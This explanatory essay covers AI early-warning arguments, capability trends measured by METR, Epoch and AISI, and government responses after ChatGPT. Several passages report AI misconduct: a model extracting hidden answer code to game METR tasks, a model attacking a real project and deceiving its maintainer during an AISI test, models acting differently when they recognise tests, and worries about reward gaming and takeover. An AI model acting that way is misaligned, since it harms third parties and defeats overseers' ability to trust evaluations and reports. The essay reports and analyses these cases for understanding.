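Even if most people privately expect great changes, they may not act until they know that others expect them too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) that no event would ever give people that assurance about AGI. He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke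 entered the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but students who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded only 10 per cent.

Nobody wants to look panicky, so people try to appear calm while they check how others are reacting, and everyone sees calm faces. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Yudkowsky pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. People obey the alarm because it creates common knowledge. Everyone has heard it and knows that everyone else has too, so nobody will look foolish for leaving.

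Yudkowsky was answering people who said it was too early to work on AI safety. He thought they were in effect waiting for some later event to tell everyone that it was time to start. He objected first that a distant deadline doesn't justify doing nothing now. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. He also doubted that the event would come. In 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, but he and his brother achieved it two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he supervised one. If the inventors could be so wrong about their own work, outsiders had little hope of seeing a breakthrough coming. Progress also depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else judges by what is common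 knowledge in the field. Yudkowsky accepted that there would be signs of progress, but he thought people would always be able to argue about what they meant.

Yudkowsky thought that AI researchers might be convinced once a system seemed intelligent in conversation, but he assumed that such a system would already be AGI. That assumption looks wrong today. After its release, a reader of the essay wrote that ChatGPT seemed pretty smart in conversation and asked whether it was an AGI or the reader was mistaken. The reader was right that it seemed smart, but it was not an AGI. Fluent conversation turned out to be possible well before general competence, so the sign that Yudkowsky expected at the very end came early. This is an important point in favour of the view that the world was lucky.

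In 2023 a staff member at MIRI, which had long tried to warn the public about AI, wrote that seven months of media appearances and polling had shown the public to be far more receptive than MIRI expected. MIRI was used to failing to persuade people in the technology industry. The staff member wrote that once ordinary people could try GPT-4, talk of AGI "no longer feels like far-flung science fiction". MIRI wanted to be heard, which may have coloured this impression, and nobody tested whether GPT-4 was the cause. But the staff member was also admitting that MIRI had misjudged the public, and later polls are consistent with the account. Leading figures in the field also spoke up that spring. VentureBeat reported that the pioneering AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called ChatGPT a "wake-up call", and that at the end of May the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement comparing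 the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Other evidence favours Yudkowsky. The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists feats once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at chess and Go, passing the Turing test (conversing so well that a judge takes the machine for a person), creating art and driving cars. AI systems achieved them all, and most people did not conclude that AGI was near. The explainer suggests that an event such as a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could serve as an alarm if everyone agreed beforehand on what it meant. Models from two laboratories reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, but there had been no such agreement and no alarm followed.

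ChatGPT's release in 2022 did not settle for the public whether AI is dangerous, since one person's warning could still cause a sensation nearly four years later. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there, and wrote a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post had 142 million views within a day and a half. Anthropic's head of alignment science replied that AI could kill humanity and put the odds of this happening within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Politicians from both parties called for action. VandeHei and Allen point out that many people, including the head of Anthropic, had been telling them similar things for years.

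ChatGPT disproved part of Yudkowsky's argument by helping to make worry about AI respectable, which is much of what a fire alarm does for people in a smoky room. But his main prediction was that nothing would produce agreement that time was short or about what everyone should now do, and ChatGPT did not. By 2026 anyone could see from polls that most Americans were worried, so pluralistic ignorance can no longer explain much of the delay. The obstacle looks more like the "inconvenient warning" of 2001, which officials believed but found too burdensome to act on.

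Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay noted that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. The reader suggested that a somewhat arbitrary AI milestone could also serve as an alarm if institutions had already rehearsed what to do when a model passed it.

### What a conversation leaves out

A chat window shows how well a model answers questions, but dangerous autonomy depends on what a model does over hours or days without anyone prompting it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what most users don't see. By August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees had begun building tools to keep track of the agents.

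Few people elsewhere work like this. VandeHei and Allen contrast an Anthropic data scientist, who watches the models improve every day, with a mid-career manager who uses a chatbot to search and to write better emails, and does not understand the fuss. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) offers firmer evidence from a national survey of American workers. It describes the use of generative AI at work as "widespread but shallow" because workers use it in many occupations and tasks, but in most of these fewer than half of them do.

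Companies sell agents to the public too, so anyone who wants to see one work can do so, and journalists, officials and researchers can look on everyone else's behalf. For most people, though, agents in 2026 are roughly where GPT-3 was in 2021. They are available, but setting one a demanding task takes some skill, and judging the result takes more. In the Pew survey that Novak reports, only 6 per cent of Americans used Claude, although staff at Anthropic, which makes it, rely on it for much of their work. People can worry about control without having seen an agent, as the AP-NORC poll suggests they do. They may be right about the general danger and still not know how close it is.

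Chatbots also make obvious mistakes, and someone who notices a silly one may decide that AI is a toy. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it admitted that the chatbot might claim not to know an answer and then give it correctly when the question was slightly reworded. According to VentureBeat, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan tested it on basic questions about information security and found that most of the answers sounded plausible but were wrong. Altman wrote that ChatGPT was good enough at some things to create "a misleading impression of greatness".

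Altman worried that people would think too highly of ChatGPT. Its visible errors helped correct that, and a warning that exaggerates what today's AI can do will lose its audience when people try the AI themselves. The errors do not seem to have left people believing that AI is useless, since the public and Anthropic's staff agree closely about its present abilities. They may have done more harm to people's ability to foresee AI progress. Someone who remembers a chatbot that could not count the letters in a word may find it hard to imagine the same kind of system doing a scientist's job in 2030, even if they judge today's models fairly.

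The most serious difficulty is that better behaviour in conversation is weak evidence about how a model will act when it has a long task, access to computers and nobody watching. Companies train chatbots to be helpful and polite, and they have good reason to remove behaviour that upsets customers. When the Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the problem was obvious and Microsoft quickly restricted it. But a company could fix every fault that users complain about and leave more dangerous ones in place, and the model would still seem to the public to be getting safer.

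Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on LessWrong, described a wider version of this problem in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025). Legible problems are obvious enough for company leaders and policymakers to understand, so they are unlikely to allow a system's release until those problems are solved. Illegible problems are obscure or lie in a common blind spot, so leaders may release the system anyway. Dai concluded that working on legible problems can do little good or even some harm, because solving them brings forward the release of very powerful AI and leaves less time for the illegible ones. The argument depends on leaders holding back a system with a known, serious flaw, which commercial pressure makes doubtful. If they would release it anyway, solving legible problems is worth more than Dai allows. But the distinction also explains how people can easily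 see what a chatbot is able to do and still miss a danger.

Americans mostly report dangers they can picture from their own lives. Besides the fears of job loss and dependence in Anthropic's survey, 69 per cent told Elon University's pollsters that AI would weaken bonds between people, and 39 per cent of users said they were growing too dependent on language models for answers. These harms may be serious, and people are well placed to notice them, but they are very different from the danger of an AI system that pursues its own aims and resists being stopped.

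Yet many people also fear losing control of AI, and not all of them learned that fear from the industry. In a September 2025 interview with Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, Pew's Eileen Yam described a "night and day" difference between a wary public and much more optimistic AI experts. One of the public's main fears was that AI could not be controlled, and the politeness of chatbots had evidently not removed it. But people with this general fear cannot tell from a chatbot which models are becoming harder to control, or what would make them safer.

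The public relies on people who have studied the models to explain what chatbots don't show, and the best informed of them often work for the companies that build the models. Chatbots have probably made such people more credible, as MIRI found in 2023, but working for those companies also makes them easy to doubt. VandeHei and Allen write that when AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics see either hypocrisy or marketing.

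## How gradually AI abilities rose, and how long before dangerous autonomy

The best evidence of how fast AI has improved comes from organisations that test models on long and difficult tasks, because a chat window shows little of what a model can do unsupervised. Their results bear on two premises of the early-warning argument: that abilities rose in steps small enough to learn from, and that this happened years before dangerous autonomy. General ability rose fairly steadily, but faster than nearly everyone forecast, and at least one dangerous skill took a larger step than the averages suggest.

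### The length of task a model can complete

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It gives models and people the same tasks and records how long the people take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks and does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours. An AI agent usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

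The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can check the answers. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that converts the length of a task into a probability of success, *p*. If *h* is the model's horizon and *t* is the time a person needs, the curve has this form:

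*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 12 hours would succeed 80 per cent of the time at three-hour tasks and 25 per cent of the time at 36-hour tasks. Real results are less tidy. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

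The horizon has grown exponentially since 2019. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole record and 131 days for models released since 2023. The latest results come from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with less than fourfold at a doubling time of 196 days.

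Estimates for single models are much less certain than the trend. METR regarded anything above 16 hours as unreliable on its older set of tasks, because too few of them were long enough. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes broke the rules, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gives a horizon of over 270 hours, but that figure partly reflects the model's ability to find hidden answers, which is worth knowing about but is not what METR set out to measure.

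The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks attracted stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

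Some doublings can be harder to achieve than others, even when the doubling time is steady. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs to do it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. In the new estimates, difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In the early years, someone who followed only the headline figure could have mistaken a small improvement for a large one.

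The measure also favours work that software can mark, where developers can most easily use reinforcement learning. METR added some tasks that call for judgement in its November update, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did poorly on them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) also tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

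These failures suggest that dangerous autonomy is probably further off than a horizon of a working week on tidy software tasks would imply. An AI system trying to evade human control would have to deal with people, unfamiliar computers and unexpected setbacks, without quick feedback on whether its plan was working.

### A steady rise that got faster

Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem step by step before they answer. The best non-reasoning models had gained about 6 points a year.

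On Epoch's list of record-holders, no new record from March 2025 to June 2026 beat the previous one by much more than three points. But Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record. Epoch's trend line, fitted to models up to June, gives 168 for that week, with a 90 per cent prediction interval from about 164 to 174. The trend rises 14 points a year, so Fable 5.2 arrived about five months early. Its score is at the top of the interval, so it may be an unusually good model or the start of a faster trend.

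An earlier Epoch AI analysis used estimates going back to December 2021, though those from before 2023 are very uncertain. It dated the acceleration to April 2024, when progress rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. It also found that METR's time horizons began to grow about 40 per cent faster in October 2024. The analyses give different months, but each shows progress speeding up markedly in 2024, well after ChatGPT's public release.

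An acceleration in progress can shorten the warning time much more than a jump. A jump that brings a model five months early shortens the warning by five months. If some danger is four years away at the current pace and the pace doubles, the warning shrinks by two years. Nobody could have learned from trying ChatGPT in 2022 that progress would speed up.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures abilities more closely connected to control. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers results up to October 2025 from tests of more than 30 systems. Some of these tests use simplified versions of the steps an AI system would take to self-replicate, or copy itself onto other computers without help. The success rate on them rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that would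 take a person an hour, and by mid-2025 they did so more than 40 per cent of the time. The length of hacking task that a model could complete half the time grew from under ten minutes to over an hour, and AISI estimated that it doubled at least every eight months.

Two end points don't show how smooth the rise between them was. Success rates on a fixed set of tests also tend to climb quickly once models can do the typical task, so a rise from 5 to 60 per cent does not mean that models became twelve times better at copying themselves. AISI's figures do establish that the abilities relevant to losing control of AI improved along with the ones customers pay for, and that a government could see it happening.

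AISI also found that a model's abilities can rise after its release. In late 2024, better software for running models as agents raised the success rate on a standard programming test almost 40 per cent above that of the best model with only a minimal set-up. Outsiders who tested a model only at its release would have underestimated what people could soon do with it.

### The jump in hacking ability

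In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations. Sceptics suspected exaggeration. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen public cybersecurity tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, was two to three months ahead.

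Most of those tests measure whether a model can exploit a known software flaw, for instance to run its own code on someone else's computer. Epoch could not establish a comparable jump in finding unknown flaws. The 21 large organisations it tracked recorded 142 per cent more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262 per cent more in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools.

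AISI, which had early access, reached a similar view. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up at a time when hacking ability was already rising rapidly, with the most significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. According to Epoch, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one of AISI's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, and no other model had ever completed it.

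A modest improvement can produce a result like that. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the attack about 4 per cent of the time (0.9^30). If its reliability at each step rises to 99 per cent, it completes the attack about 74 per cent of the time. Real agents can retry a step, so these numbers are only illustrative. But someone who tracked only whole attacks would see almost no successes and then many, even though the reliability of single steps had risen gradually.

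Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, made the same point without the arithmetic, that straight lines on graphs do not rule out huge jumps in practical effect. He was undecided about whether Anthropic had overstated the case, but suggested that even if Mythos Preview was no great advance on other models, people had been "sleeping on AI and cyber" and it made them notice something that was already becoming true. If he is right, the gradual improvement before April did little to alert people, and the model that finally did was already dangerous in the wrong hands.

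The tests added to the confusion. Many of the tests people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were so easy for both models that neither could score much higher, and some published results came from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. The size of the jump became clear only after researchers built harder tests and AISI tried the final version. Seven months ahead of trend is still a moderate surprise, equal to roughly one or two doublings at the rates METR and AISI have measured. The second premise therefore holds well for general ability but less well for hacking, where defenders could have used those months to repair software.

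### Whether people read the trend correctly

People can learn little from AI progress even when it comes in steps small enough to learn from. Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences, asking when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released, the combined answers gave an even chance of this by 2060. By the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), that date had moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047.

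GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, so the researchers had some new evidence. But models had been improving for years before that, and specialists had more opportunity than anyone to notice. Their answers also depended heavily on the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked the similar-sounding question of when machines would be able to do every occupation, researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an even chance only by 2116. Forecasts that differ by almost 70 years depending on the wording are weak evidence about the date, but the change from one year to the next is better evidence that the experts were surprised.

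Forecasts over short periods are easier to check. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave it only a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40. The record then was about five hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5. Less than two months later, METR estimated that the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, but Cotra already thought her prediction was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

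Cotra knew the data well, and the mistake came from a reasonable choice about which part of the trend to extend. If Opus 4.5's five-hour time horizon had doubled every 196 days, the long-run rate, it would have reached about 20 hours by the end of 2026. If it had doubled every 131 days, the rate since 2023, it would have reached about 42 hours. Cotra's forecast was much closer to the slower rate's result. By November the best models were handling tasks of about a working week, close to what the faster rate implied, though METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough.

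In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd had been more bullish than most, but even he guessed that models would score only 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 per cent by September.

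The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) covers a more distant milestone, AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it comes this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Todd's results are a reason to trust those dates less, especially the superforecasters', but they do not prove the dates wrong. A forecaster can underestimate progress in coding and mathematics and still be right that AI will take decades to develop good judgement, and METR's November results are compatible with that.

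So the trend gave outsiders a fair chance to learn, and most of them learned late.

### Which parts of dangerous autonomy have arrived

Dangerous autonomy is easier to date when divided into stages. An AI system has to complete long tasks without supervision, have skills that could do severe harm, use those skills against people in ways its developers did not intend, and carry on when people try to stop it. The stages can come in a different order, and a system that has reached some of them may still be easy to control.

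In 2026, the best models became able to work unsupervised for long periods, at least on software tasks with a clear definition of success. By April, their skills could also do severe harm, and Mythos Preview could turn flaws in widely used software into working attacks. A person could misuse such a model even if it had no aims of its own, so the warning period for AI-assisted hacking had ended by then, though the one for dangerous autonomy had not.

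In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, engaged in harmful conduct that nobody intended. It acted against a real software project outside the test and used deception on its maintainer. AISI described the case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and said that no harm resulted. The model had internet access and the usual safeguards against hacking were off, so the incident does not show how it would behave for an ordinary customer.

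AISI then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real and unrelated person. The model attacked no less often, even though it would often say, when AISI asked it separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This fits the worry that a model's answers in conversation are a poor predictor of what it does during a long task. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising a test and may not carry over to real work.

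There is much less evidence for the last stage, in which a model carries on against human resistance. In its 2025 report, AISI found no sign of models trying to copy themselves unless a tester had set them the task. Models could sometimes underperform on purpose in a test when told to, but AISI had not seen them do so unprompted. The July incident came after that report and makes its findings somewhat less reassuring. But doing harm during a test does not show that a model has lasting aims, or that it could survive a determined effort to shut it down.

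METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published on 20 October 2026, is the most direct outside judgement. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims that people did not intend). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well.

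METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. If limited ability is the main protection, each new model reduces that protection, and METR's own measurements show that ability is growing fast. The review supports the view that dangerous autonomy had not arrived by the summer of 2026, but it gives little reason to expect much notice before dangerous autonomy arrives.

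### How long the warning has been

People can reasonably disagree about when outsiders recognised the danger, so the table gives the approximate number of months from four possible starting dates. The months in the April column run to Mythos Preview, and those in the July column run to the AISI incident. The last column is a minimum that is still growing, because no AI system had clearly reached full dangerous autonomy by December 2026.

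| Start of the clock | To April 2026 | To July 2026 | To December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 announced, February 2019 | 86 | 89 | at least 94 |
| GPT-3 opened to developers, June 2020 | 70 | 73 | at least 78 |
| ChatGPT released, 30 November 2022 | 40 | 43 | at least 48 |
| AI leaders' statement on extinction, 30 May 2023 | 34 | 37 | at least 42 |

Counting the warning period from GPT-3 instead of ChatGPT adds two and a half years, and counting from GPT-2 adds almost four. An earlier start is right for the small group of researchers who saw those models as a sign of what was coming. The survey results suggest that they were a minority even in their own field, and few people outside it had heard of either model. ChatGPT is the natural starting point for the public, while the starting point for governments may be the statement on extinction risk from AI in the spring of 2023.

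The third premise meets the "years before" test on any of these dates. How much time there was to spare depends on when the response began and how long it took. An institution that needed three years to build protections against AI-assisted hacking would have finished four months before Mythos Preview if it had begun on the day ChatGPT came out, and two months late if it had waited for the statement on extinction. With either start, it would have been in time for dangerous autonomy, with a year or less to spare by December 2026 and an unknown amount of time still left before such autonomy arrives.

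Estimates of that unknown period differ enormously. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, said in a Toronto lecture in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia's report of the lecture, his reasoning is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and models are learning to game the grading. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol is a small example of the behaviour Christiano has in mind, though cheating on a programming test is far from taking power.

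Christiano's warning and the Forecasting Research Institute's medians do not directly contradict each other. A high risk of takeover within three years still leaves a good chance that no takeover happens in that time, and the Institute asked about professional work, not takeover. An AI system might become uncontrollable while still worse than people at many jobs. Even so, someone who expects AI to match good professionals only around 2050 will usually think Christiano's three years are far too short.

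The difference depends largely on whether METR's trend will continue and how much it matters. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a thousandfold in three years, from a working week to roughly twenty years of one person's work. The pace could also increase. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 which suggests that AI may already be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Someone who expects dangerous autonomy to take several more decades has to believe either that this growth will slow greatly or that skill at tasks software can grade will not turn into the judgement needed to act in the world.

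The tests METR's staff marked by hand give some support to the second possibility, because models could not produce a single useful evaluation. But METR has only just begun to measure judgement this way, so there is no trend to extend yet.

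## Whether ChatGPT caused governments to act

The fourth premise of the early-warning argument is that governments acted because they had seen what the models could do. The year after ChatGPT's release is the best period to test this, because several governments did more about advanced AI than ever before and many of the people involved explained why. ChatGPT very probably brought forward the American executive order on AI and the first safety institutes. It also seems to have changed a European law that was already well advanced. It had no part in the American controls on chip exports to China, which were introduced before its release.

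### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

For four months after ChatGPT's release, most of the news was about new products. Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. Organised opposition began in the last week of March, and *Rage Against the Intelligent Machines*, in Communications of the ACM, follows it almost day by day. On 27 March Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported that criminals could use chatbots to write convincing fraudulent emails in many languages and produce malicious software with little or no knowledge of coding. Two days later the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against technologies that threaten humanity's survival, published an open letter in which it asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 people signed it at the outset, including Bengio,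 the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, but the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not.

On 30 March a Washington advocacy group asked the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, to suspend OpenAI's GPT products. On 5 April President Biden said that technology companies had a responsibility to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. Later that month the British government announced a taskforce on the most advanced models.

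The warnings then grew more drastic. In March, Bengio had explained that the likely danger was people misusing tools like GPT-4, through malice or ignorance, and that the open letter did not claim GPT-4 would become autonomous. Ord recounts that in May, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern neural-network research, asked governments to respond to existential risks from AI, meaning risks of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Both then signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, soon issued a similar statement.

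The largest government measures came in the second half of the year. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), a yearly compilation of AI statistics, includes a timeline of them. On 21 July the White House obtained voluntary promises from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to test their systems before launch, share information about risks and disclose when content is AI-generated. On 30 October Biden signed an executive order. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that it used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry, to make leading developers share their safety test results with the government. The order also required federal agencies to write safety standards and guidance on labelling AI-generated content, with deadlines of 90 days to a year.

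Two days later the British government opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Britain turned its taskforce, which had arranged early access to some companies' models, into the AI Safety Institute. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, was the first government-backed body devoted to the safety of advanced AI. The United States announced its own institute the same week.

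### What was already under way

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for those it classed as high-risk, and placed few requirements on the rest. A general-purpose language model fits badly into this scheme because the same model can write a poem or screen job applicants.

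The final law therefore has separate rules for the models themselves. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 9 December 2023, just after the year in question ended. HaystackID's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index highlights rapid growth and widening governance gaps* summarises the law's requirements. The developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and summarise the training data. If the model poses a systemic risk, which the law ties to training with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the developer must also notify the Commission and take safety measures.

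The Council of the EU, where member governments negotiate, included provisions on general-purpose AI in the position it adopted on 6 December 2022. That was six days after ChatGPT's launch, too soon for ministries to have been responding to it, so ChatGPT does not account for the whole addition. It more plausibly explains why a technical amendment grew into one of the main parts of the law. China's rules on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video and sound) also came too soon for ChatGPT to have played a part. Stanford HAI dates them to 10 January 2023, less than six weeks after the launch.

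The export controls are the strongest evidence against the view that ChatGPT caused governments to act. The United States announced them in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and had begun work on them in 2021. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* repeats Semafor's description of Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, as one of their key architects. In the ChinaTalk interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he traced his conviction about AI to 2018–2020, and above all to two events of 2020. These were a paper on scaling laws, which describe how predictably a language model improves as its developers use more computing power, and GPT-3, which showed that spending heavily on such models produced results. That summer, he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that American policy should focus on computing power instead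 of data.

Buchanan and a few colleagues then spent 2021 and 2022 persuading the rest of the government, while the world was preoccupied with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. He is proud that they acted "before the whole world woke up". He has an obvious interest in this account, but the dates support it.

His account shows that an important measure did not depend on a chatbot, public alarm or agreement that AI was dangerous. Officials justified the controls by talking about nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and Buchanan thinks the policy made sense even for someone who did not expect very powerful AI. Yet a language model and a published paper about language models had convinced him. Visible progress did warn part of the American government two years before ChatGPT, because a handful of officials had access to the technical evidence and could understand it without a demonstration aimed at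 the public.

American states also considered more than 150 bills on AI and algorithmic tools between 2019 and 2022, according to *How new issues become polarized*. Much of the early legislation dealt with public bodies' use of these tools, and it gradually spread to private business, including insurance pricing and automated vehicles. This legislation was about how people use particular systems and had little to do with what a laboratory might build next, which was the new subject in 2023.

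### What officials said had moved them

The most direct evidence is a demonstration in the Oval Office. Levy (2024) writes in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* that Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, brought a laptop to the president in March 2023. Diamond, in *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, puts the meeting in early April. An aide asked ChatGPT to summarise a Supreme Court case between New Jersey and Delaware, Biden's home state, and to turn it into a Bruce Springsteen song. According to Varanasi (2024), in *Biden used ChatGPT for the first time. Here's how that went*, the group also had it explain the case to a first grader.

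Prabhakar recalled Biden saying, "Wow, I can't believe it could do that." Biden later asked his staff to deal with the risks, and by Prabhakar's account that request led to the executive order. Levy says outright that "this all happened because ChatGPT had stunned the world."

Levy was summarizing events as a journalist, and Prabhakar was describing the effect of a demonstration she had arranged. The timing does little to show what caused the government to act, because the demonstration, the open letter, the complaint to the Federal Trade Commission and Biden's remark about product safety all came within a few weeks. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur who had signed the letter, thought the remark echoed the complaint. If he was right, the advocates' arguments had reached Biden at about the same time as ChatGPT.

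Boak and O'Brien collected a longer list of influences from the White House. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake images of himself and his dog and hearing software imitate a voice from three seconds of recording. These experiences led Biden to give priority to labelling AI-generated content. He also thought the government had been late to deal with social media and did not want to repeat the mistake. Labour and civil rights groups pressed for protection against harms that were already happening, such as mistaken arrests after faulty facial recognition. Reed also said Biden found plenty more to worry about when the two of them watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine.

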